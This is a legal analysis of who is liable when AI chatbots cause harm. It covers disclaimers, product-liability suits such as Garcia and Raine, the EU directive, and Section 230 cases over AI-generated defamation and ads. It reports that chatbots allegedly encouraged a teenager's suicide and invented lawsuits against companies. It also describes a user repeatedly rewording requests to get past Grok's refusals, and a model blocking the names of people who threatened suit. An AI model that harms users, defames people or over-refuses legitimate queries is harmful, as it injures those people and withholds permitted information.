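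Lawyers disagreed about how much the rule's wording would protect OpenAI. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen saw it as an open attempt to shift responsibility to users, and thought people bear some responsibility for knowing that a machine is not their lawyer or doctor. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, thought the rule would make malpractice claims harder, since they usually require something like an agreement to give legal advice. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel was unsure it would work as a defence, but pointed out that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking it. He expected the rule to hurt people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep using ChatGPT anyway.

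The rule is more convincing against a business that sells ChatGPT's answers as legal advice than against a person asking about their own eviction, who isn't obviously "providing" advice to anyone. If OpenAI knows that people ask such questions and lets the model answer, the rule suggests that OpenAI foresaw the danger. A court could reasonably ask why OpenAI relied on a sentence in its policies when it could have changed the model's behaviour. That question may come up in a Florida pastor's suit, which alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

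### Which disclaimers are likely to hold?

The table assumes that the victim can otherwise prove a claim, and that any customer validly accepted the terms.

| Victim | Harm | Is the disclaimer or cap likely to hold? |
|---|---|---|
| American business customer | Financial loss | Yes, except for fraud or wilful harm and, in many states, gross negligence |
| American consumer | Small financial loss | Probably |
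| American consumer | Physical injury | Uncertain for an online service; probably not for a physical product |
| EU consumer | Financial loss | Doubtful if the cap is very low |
| EU consumer | Physical injury | Probably not |
| British consumer | Physical injury caused by negligence | No |
| Third party | Physical injury | No, though warnings may shift some fault to the user |
| Third party | Damage to reputation | Not as a contract term, but warnings may defeat the claim |

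## Can an AI system be treated as a defective product?

Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because he could not show that the company had been careless. Someone with a physical injury may not have to show carelessness, because product liability depends mainly on whether a product was defective. But a court first has to accept that an AI system is a product, a question American courts have only begun to consider.

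### What the victim has to prove

The victim must show that what hurt them was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. American courts mostly leave purely financial losses to contract law, so a company that lost $2 million because of a faulty output would still be limited by the provider's cap. The neighbour in the laundry room has a physical injury, and it usually doesn't matter that they never bought anything. Florida's highest court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

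The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, as when a filter for dangerous chemicals fails to load on one of the provider's servers. It has a design defect if the design itself was unreasonably dangerous, which might be true of an assistant that never had such a filter. The third kind is a failure to warn, in which the company knew or should have known of a risk and did not adequately disclose it. For instance, the provider might have known that its model often got household chemistry wrong and not told the retailer.

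Language models fit these categories awkwardly because their answers vary by chance. A model might answer the mould question safely 999 times and recommend the chlorine mixture once. The neighbour could call the dangerous answer a manufacturing defect, since the provider never intended it. The provider would reply that the variation is part of the design and that every customer gets the same model. Most lawsuits over chatbots therefore focus on design and warnings.

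A claim can also fail on causation. If the bottle carried a clear warning against mixing and the shopper ignored it, the retailer and the provider will argue that the shopper caused the injury. The neighbour would answer that it is foreseeable that people will trust a shop's advice about its own products.

### A design claim in numbers

In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarises the law, published an influential test for design defects. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Courts apply this "risk-utility test" by weighing the alternative's benefits against its costs.

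Suppose the retailer's assistant gives ten million cleaning answers a year, and one in a million leads to a gas injury that costs $100,000. That makes ten injuries and $1 million in losses a year. The neighbour's expert proposes a filter that checks each answer against a list of chemicals that react dangerously. It would prevent eight of the ten injuries and cost one cent per answer. It would also block some harmless answers, and each such mistake would waste $2 of a shopper's time.

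| | Filter blocks 0.5% of harmless answers | Filter blocks 5% of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Injury costs prevented | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Cost of running the filter | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of wrongly blocked answers | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Net result | $600,000 gain | $300,000 loss |

The existing design is probably defective if the expert can offer the more accurate filter, but probably not if the cruder one is the best the expert can offer. Juries seldom calculate this precisely, but the outcome could still depend on an error rate that only the company has measured.

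The provider's profit doesn't affect whether the system is defective. At three cents each, ten million answers bring in $300,000, and the filter would cost a third of that. The provider can argue that the filter costs more than it saves, but not that its margins are too thin to pay for it.

Even with the good filter, two people a year would be hurt. They would probably have no design claim, because the company had already adopted the safer design. Liability for design defects is therefore much closer to negligence than the word "strict" suggests.

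California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, makes it easier for victims to win. Once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A victim can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, if consumers have clear expectations about that kind of product.

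### Products, services and ideas

Strict liability developed around physical goods such as cars and water heaters. If a court treats a chatbot as a service, the victim usually has to prove negligence instead, which is harder, but the company can still be held liable. Epstein Becker Green gives the example of *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, in which an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT. If the court treated ChatGPT as a service, it could hold the chatbot to something like the standard of a lawyer.

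Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

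The chlorine advice partly resembles both. Like the encyclopedia, it is text that someone reads and decides to follow. But a book's author wrote each sentence, and a reader can compare editions. The assistant composes an answer to one shopper's question, and the retailer offers the assistant as a tool for choosing products.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first major ruling on the question came in a case about a teenager's death. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. He became attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

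The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service rather than a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its output. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The court therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

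Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The design complaints were that the app had no age check, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that imitated human hesitation. The complaints about content concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Conway drew on a Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product in a case where a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver.

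This distinction may be hard to maintain. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But a better filter could have stopped almost any harmful answer, so a good lawyer can present almost any complaint about content as one about design. The neighbour, for example, would sue over the missing filter rather than the bad chemistry. If courts always accept this argument, the rule that ideas are not products will have very little effect in chatbot cases.

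*Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and no other court has to follow it. It is weak support for the claim that courts are extending the design-based approach from social media to AI, though Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as confirmation.

Conway's treatment of Google matters more for companies that supply models to other businesses. Cardozo left open in 1916 whether the maker of a component owes a duty to the final user. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially helped to build the part into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied the specialised computing it needed. Conway held that these allegations were enough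 for the claim to continue, though merely publishing similar technology would not have been. By the same reasoning, a provider that helps a retailer set up its assistant takes on more risk than one that just sells access.

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything.

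Garcia also claimed unjust enrichment, under which a defendant must give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. This is the part of the case closest to coupling by revenue. Conway let the claim continue because Setzer had given the company subscription fees and personal data, and it was too early to say that access to the app was adequate compensation for the data. The premium plan cost $9.99 a month, so Setzer would have paid only about $110 even if he had subscribed from his first day. Unless a court put a high value on the data, this claim would have been worth very little compared with a claim for the death.

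No jury decided these questions. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

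### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

The Raines' best argument on design may be that OpenAI already had a safer alternative. They allege that it used technology to cut off users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the safeguard was impractical. It could still argue that abruptly ending a conversation might harm someone in crisis, a risk that doesn't arise when it refuses to reproduce song lyrics.

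OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. It relied on its terms of use, which require parental permission for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

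OpenAI's terms may help the company more as evidence than as a contract. Adam's parents are suing partly on their own behalf and did not agree to the terms themselves, and minors can usually cancel their contracts, as Garcia said she was doing on her son's behalf. But a jury could treat a broken rule as a sign that the user was partly at fault, and California law lets it reduce the award by the victim's share of fault. California law also requires manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI evidently foresaw self-harm, since it wrote a rule against it.

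The case has not gone to trial. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate it with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift expected the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a single day, and five private plaintiffs filed complaints around the same time (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

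One group of claims involves a victim much like the neighbour. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to both deaths. The claim over Adams's death is in state court, and the claim over Soelberg's is in federal court. In April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the Soelberg case while the state case went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The claim over Adams's death could show whether a company owes anything to people its users hurt.

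As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided a product liability claim over a chatbot's answers. The closest verdict came in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a social media case in which a 20-year-old woman blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for addiction and depression. A California jury found in her favour in March 2026. The judge had allowed the jury to treat the algorithm's design as the company's own conduct, separate from the posts the algorithm displayed. A chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content, because the system the company designed also generates the content.

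### The European directive

The European Union has settled through legislation much of what is still disputed in American courts. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update can bring an older system under the new rules.

Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, victims there cannot sue a company under the directive itself, because directives bind governments, not private companies. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could, and some victims might be able to claim compensation from the state.

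The directive defines software as a product, and its preamble specifically includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A chatbot that costs the user nothing is not automatically exempt, because supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as a commercial activity.

However, the preamble also states that information is not a product. Companies could cite this along with a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper. Its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that chlorine advice is no different. The neighbour could reply that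 the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the AI system generated it, and that legislators who included AI systems must have expected some of them to do harm through text. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that the victim did not use exclusively for work. It also covers the loss of data not used for professional purposes, so someone whose agent deletes their family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the student in Dublin who lost €5,000 through bad tax advice could not claim under it, and neither could a subscriber whose agent bought tickets to the wrong Birmingham.

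A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets considerable help. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

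- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. These rules could decide the neighbour's case. The neighbour could start with the shopper's chat and their own medical records, then ask for the company's logs and safety tests. If the company withheld them, it would have to prove that its product was safe.

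One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though states may exclude this defence for some products. It looks weak for false answers, because everyone in the industry knows that models produce them, but it could be stronger for a kind of failure that no researcher had seen. Another defence is normally available if the defect arose after release, but not if it was caused by an update, or a missing safety update, under the company's control.

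The retailer and the provider could both be liable for the full loss, the retailer as maker of the assistant and the provider as maker of a component. The provider would not be liable if the defect came from the retailer's design or instructions, such as an order to recommend two products wherever possible, so liability would come close to following control.

The ban on contracting out of these rules protects only the injured person. A provider that pays the neighbour could still use an indemnity to recover the money from the retailer.

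The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have made evidence easier to get and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims with purely financial losses therefore depend on contract law and each country's negligence law.

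### American bills

New Jersey bill A5607 would classify chatbots as consumer products. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user", and could be liable even after taking all reasonable care. The bill covers general-purpose and customer-service chatbots. It applies to businesses that distribute them as well as developers, so it would cover the retailer in the laundry-room case.

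As Giella describes it, this duty is broader than ordinary product liability in one respect, because it does not mention a defect. The two people a year whom the chemical filter fails to protect might recover damages under it if they were users. The neighbour, who was not a user, would have to rely on the bill's other main provision. EPIC, a privacy organisation that helped write the model for the bill, says in *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* that this provision expressly opens chatbots to product liability claims.

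Legislators introduced A5607 on 5 October 2026. A state Assembly committee approved it 5 to 1, with one abstention, on 19 October and sent it to the appropriations committee, where it remained in mid-November. Both chambers would have to pass it before it reached the governor.

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The bill also restricts contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, which could make the liability caps in providers' terms unenforceable. It will lapse when the current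 Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

California has enacted a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law does not make AI a product, and plaintiffs must still prove their claims. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people, so the law would not prevent OpenAI from arguing that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

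### Objections

Companies object that a general-purpose model has no single intended use by which to judge its safety. A lawnmower maker can study how people mow lawns, but a chatbot's users may ask about mould one minute and divorce the next. A restriction that protects one user may also make the model less useful to a nurse or a novelist. These drawbacks are real, and the risk-utility test already counts them, as the wrongly blocked answers in the example show. Generality is also a limited excuse, because once millions of people have asked a model about cleaning products, its maker can hardly call the question unforeseeable.

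A related objection is that nobody agrees on what a safer model would look like. An engineer can propose a guard for a saw and test it, but changing how a model is trained may fix one answer and spoil others, and jurors are poorly placed to judge the result. Plaintiffs don't have to design a new model, though, because they can compare a system with a rival's or with its own earlier version. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, described in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family blames an upgrade to GPT-4o for the death of a 23-year-old man, which makes the previous version an obvious comparison.

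Outsiders can also test how a product behaves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites an October assessment by Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. A jury could understand that failure, but the finding doesn't prove that a particular fix would have worked or saved a particular child.

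The free-speech objection is harder to answer. If companies must pay whenever words contribute to harm, they may stop their models from discussing suicide, drugs or weapons, even with people who have good reasons to ask. Because a mistaken history lesson and mistaken advice about chlorine are both text, a judge can't easily make a company liable for one without worrying about the other. Age checks and reporting tools are less of a problem, because a company can add them without removing any ideas. A filter for dangerous chemicals does restrict content, but the public loses little when it stops a shop's AI assistant from recommending a poisonous mixture.

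In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman suggested that plaintiffs' lawyers in such suits might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". He also thought early victories like Garcia's might prove to be false hope. The evidence so far doesn't support the first possibility for the industry as a whole, since OpenAI has kept growing while the suits against it multiplied, but small companies are more exposed.

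### When the seller runs out of money

Product liability makes a seller pay for harm caused by its product's defects, regardless of profit. If the neighbour proves that the model was defective, the award isn't limited to the three cents the provider earned. Where joint and several liability applies, the provider could owe the whole $100,000, compared with about $990 under coupling by revenue.

In practice, the seller's assets limit how much claimants can recover. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also cited high development costs. It had debts of more than $50 million, and Disney offered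 $20 million for a permanent licence to its technology.

The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes selling or licensing the company's assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer would then get the technology without the old lawsuits, and people with claims against the company would normally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. If the sale raised only Disney's $20 million and all creditors ranked equally, they would receive at most 40 cents per dollar owed, before lawyers' fees. The court scheduled the auction for 1 December and the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December.

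In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired its founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". The ruling on component makers was therefore especially important to her, because it kept Google, which could afford to pay damages, in the case.

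## Does Section 230 protect a company for what its own model writes?

Section 230, a US federal statute from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It protects Google, for example, when a search result quotes a false review. No appeals court appears to have decided whether it also protects a company whose own model wrote the falsehood. If it does, the company could use this defence to end a lawsuit before the court considers whether the product was defective or the company careless.

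Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A service that never looked at its users' posts would have been safer, and the statute removed that penalty for moderating.

### The three parts of the defence

To be protected, the defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which *47 USCS § 230* defines broadly enough to include almost any system that gives several users access to a server. ChatGPT and Claude easily qualify. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) points out that a model running entirely on the user's own device might not.

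The defence also applies only if the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, as a defamation claim does. It usually doesn't cover a claim that a company broke its own promise. The statute also excludes federal criminal law and intellectual property law from the defence, so it wouldn't help a provider whose model copied a handbook.

Most disputes about AI concern the last part, that the information must come from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. Because of the words "in part", a single statement can have several providers, including a company that helped create it. A company can't name its model as the other provider, because a model is not a person or a legal entity. It has to point to the user who wrote the prompt, or to the people who wrote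 the web pages or training data.

The hardware retailer in the laundry-room case could also try to shift responsibility to the AI company. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, asks whether an output belongs to the model's developer or the platform that deploys it. If the retailer only displayed the model's advice, it could argue that the AI company provided the information. If that argument succeeded, the neighbour would have to sue the AI company instead. The argument would be much weaker if the retailer had instructed the assistant to recommend products in pairs.

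### Material contribution

Nearly every website contributes something to what its users post, so courts need a way to decide how much a site can contribute before it loses Section 230 protection. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, from 2008. The site matched people looking for rooms and made them state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. It then used the answers to decide who saw which listings. Two housing groups sued for discrimination.

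The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that the site had no immunity for these questions or the filtering. As Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* explains, the site took an active role in creating the discriminatory content by requiring users to choose from a menu. The site kept its immunity for a blank text box where users could write whatever they liked. Under the court's test, quoted by Tushnet (2026), a website helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality".

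In the court's example, a site that edits a user's message keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork." Immunity depends on who made the message unlawful, so a company could write 199 words of a 200-word text and still be immune if the user supplied the one false accusation.

### Four outputs

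Consider an invented company, Harlow Roofing. One customer has posted a false review accusing it of stealing a deposit. A newspaper has reported that the state investigated Harlow and cleared it. An AI search tool might produce any of these outputs:

| Output | Source of the harmful part | Does Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the review and links to it | The reviewer | Almost certainly |
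| Summarises the newspaper report but omits that the state cleared Harlow | The model, by omission | Doubtful |
| States that the attorney general has sued Harlow, which no web page reports | The model | Probably not |
| Writes up a review for a user who dictates the accusation of theft | The user | Probably, if the model adds nothing harmful |

Summaries are the hardest to classify. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines a protected service to include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a kind of digest. Google also has a helpful precedent in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*. A federal appeals court held Google immune in 2016 after a search snippet ran together two adjacent court listings, so that a man's name appeared beside a child indecency case that had nothing to do with him.

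But Google's snippet contained only words from the page, whereas a model writes new sentences. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was the content provider of dossiers on individuals sold through its marketplace. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that a platform's summary of its users' reviews may also count as new content. An accurate summary of the theft accusation should probably keep its immunity under *Roommates.com*, because the reviewer supplied the accusation. The summary that omits Harlow's clearance is less likely to keep it, because the omission changes the meaning, much as deleting the word "not" would.

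If the user asks only for "a harsh review" and the model invents the stolen deposit, the harmful part came from the model. Images are even harder to classify, because a user may describe a picture in ten words and the system then makes every pixel. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reports that three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, alleging that Grok turned their photographs into sexual abuse material. According to Stanciuc, xAI alleges in its own suit against a user that Grok refused the requests and the user kept rewording them. That makes the user more culpable, but Grok still made the images.

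### Meta's advertising tools

The closest rulings so far concern advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, victims of a stock fraud sued Meta over ads on Facebook and Instagram. The ads had led them to WhatsApp groups, where fraudsters persuaded them to buy shares that became nearly worthless. The victims alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, Meta's generative AI tool that rewrites an advertiser's text and alters its images.

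In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling, including its description of an experiment by a Reuters journalist. The journalist told the tool he wanted to ask people if they were interested in 10% weekly returns. It produced ads with that question and also wrote new ones promising steady weekly income from "our proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had supplied the content. Seeborg replied that the fraudsters had inspired the new language, but that it was "still the creation of Meta".

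On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, a suit about the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs had complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protects a company that distributes someone else's fraud (Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and in May Meta invoked Section 230 again (The Next Web, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit*, 2026).

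*Bouck* is a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and the plaintiffs' success lasted less than three months. In June, Seeborg dismissed their case because a federal securities statute bars state-law suits of this kind. Their argument that Meta had made false statements that led them to buy shares had got them past Section 230, but it also made their suit a securities case. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. Even when a company loses Section 230 immunity, the claimant still has to prove a legal wrong.

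Losing the Section 230 defence still costs the company money. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company denied Section 230 protection can't appeal immediately, according to *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026). The company may therefore have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers the defence. That gives it a reason to settle even a weak claim.

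### Suits over AI search answers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The company blames Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and says its losses for 2024 were $24.7 million.

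According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint alleges that none of the pages the overview cited reported such a lawsuit. If so, Google will struggle to show that someone else provided the claim. The case has moved slowly because Google tried to transfer it to federal court. In January 2026 a judge ruled that Google had asked too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

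In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware court refused in July to dismiss a defamation suit over Google's chatbots (Adams, 2026). The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that they falsely accused him of sexual assault, stalking and taking part in the Capitol riot, among other things. In its motion, Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damage, publication to other people, or the required level of fault. It did not raise Section 230. Google also assumed, for that motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so it may contest the point later.

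Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak. His figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements comes from the chatbot, and Google replied that he can't claim the chatbot habitually produces falsehoods and also rely on its output as evidence. Adams let the allegation stand because, at this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could conceivably succeed.

Section 230 does not apply abroad, and Google has fared worse in Germany. In June 2026 a Munich court held that AI Overviews are Google's own words, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. The case began with a search that paired a company's name with the German word for a fraud scheme. Connor, a reporter for the broadcaster DW, writes that the court called the overview "a self-contained statement". The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims. PPC Land's *Munich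 court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal.

Other suits over AI Overviews are about lost traffic instead of false statements. In one ruling, a judge sided with Google against the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske, according to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*

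OpenAI's position on Section 230 has changed. Semafor quotes Sam Altman telling a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." Yet in November 2025 OpenAI argued that the statute barred the Raine family's claims over their son's suicide, according to press reports of its court filing. No court has ruled on that defence. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI, the company won on other grounds.

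### The case for and against immunity

Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the issue during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so is not protected. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* cites his remark and reports that many legal experts consider a chatbot's output the company's own speech. But Gorsuch's remark was only one justice's comment, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

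Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, also said in 2023 that it should not protect generative AI. Courts usually give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, so the statute's phrase "in whole or in part" is better evidence than their statements.

The lawyer Jess Miers argued the opposite in a 2023 article, saying that a model's output depends on the user's prompt and on text written by others, much like a search engine's automated snippets. Her argument works well when a model repeats a source or follows a detailed instruction. It is less convincing when a model invents a lawsuit, because the model created the accusation by combining words, even though every word may have come from somebody else. Human authors also learn from other people's writing, and Section 230 doesn't protect them for what they then write.

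The other argument for immunity is the free-speech objection that companies also raise against product liability. There is some evidence for it in defamation. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer rather than print certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. Blocking a name hurts other people who share it and anyone researching them.

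Immunity for every output would go too far the other way, since Wolf River could then recover nothing from Google, however careless Google had been. A narrower rule could protect companies when users defeat their safeguards. Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a company has "implemented reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvents them". In an article Reason quoted, Goldman suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators. Section 230 doesn't provide a way to divide responsibility between them, but ordinary comparative fault rules do.

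### Protected speech, someone else's words, or a product?

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, accuse internet companies of claiming to be either carriers, like a phone company, or publishers, whichever suits them. For user posts, the complaint is partly about Congress, which deliberately let services edit without being liable as publishers. For AI, the charge is that companies describe outputs as protected speech, as somebody else's statements or as their own valuable product, depending on the audience.

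Two of the three pairings cause no difficulty. An output can be both protected speech and a product, since newspapers sell speech for profit and keep their First Amendment rights. It can also be both a product and someone else's statement, since a bookshop profits from words it didn't write. The second pairing is harder to defend when a company advertises its model's discoveries, because a bookshop doesn't claim credit for the discoveries in its books.

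A company can consistently argue that an output is both protected speech and someone else's statement if it doesn't claim the speech as its own. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech, so it didn't have to claim that it had written anything, just as a library can defend its readers' right to a book it didn't write.

A company weakens its Section 230 defense further if it calls the output its own expression, because it can then hardly say that another person provided the words. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression. A federal appeals court then held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that the app's recommendations to a child were TikTok's own speech and therefore outside Section 230. That reasoning is debatable for recommendations. A newspaper's choice of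 which letters to print is its own expression even though other people wrote the letters, and Section 230 was meant to protect that kind of choice online. The reasoning is stronger for generated text, where the company contributes the words themselves.

A company could lose both its First Amendment and Section 230 arguments. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has still made an editorial choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. A court might decide that nobody at the company chose to express a particular output and that nobody outside the company provided it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* raises this risk for features that add to or modify what users post.

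AI companies face a similar tension over copyright. They defend training on other people's books partly by arguing that the use is transformative, meaning that it produces something new. A company weakens that defence if it also says its model only rearranges existing words. Both arguments can hold for different outputs, since the same model may quote existing text in one output and write something new in another.

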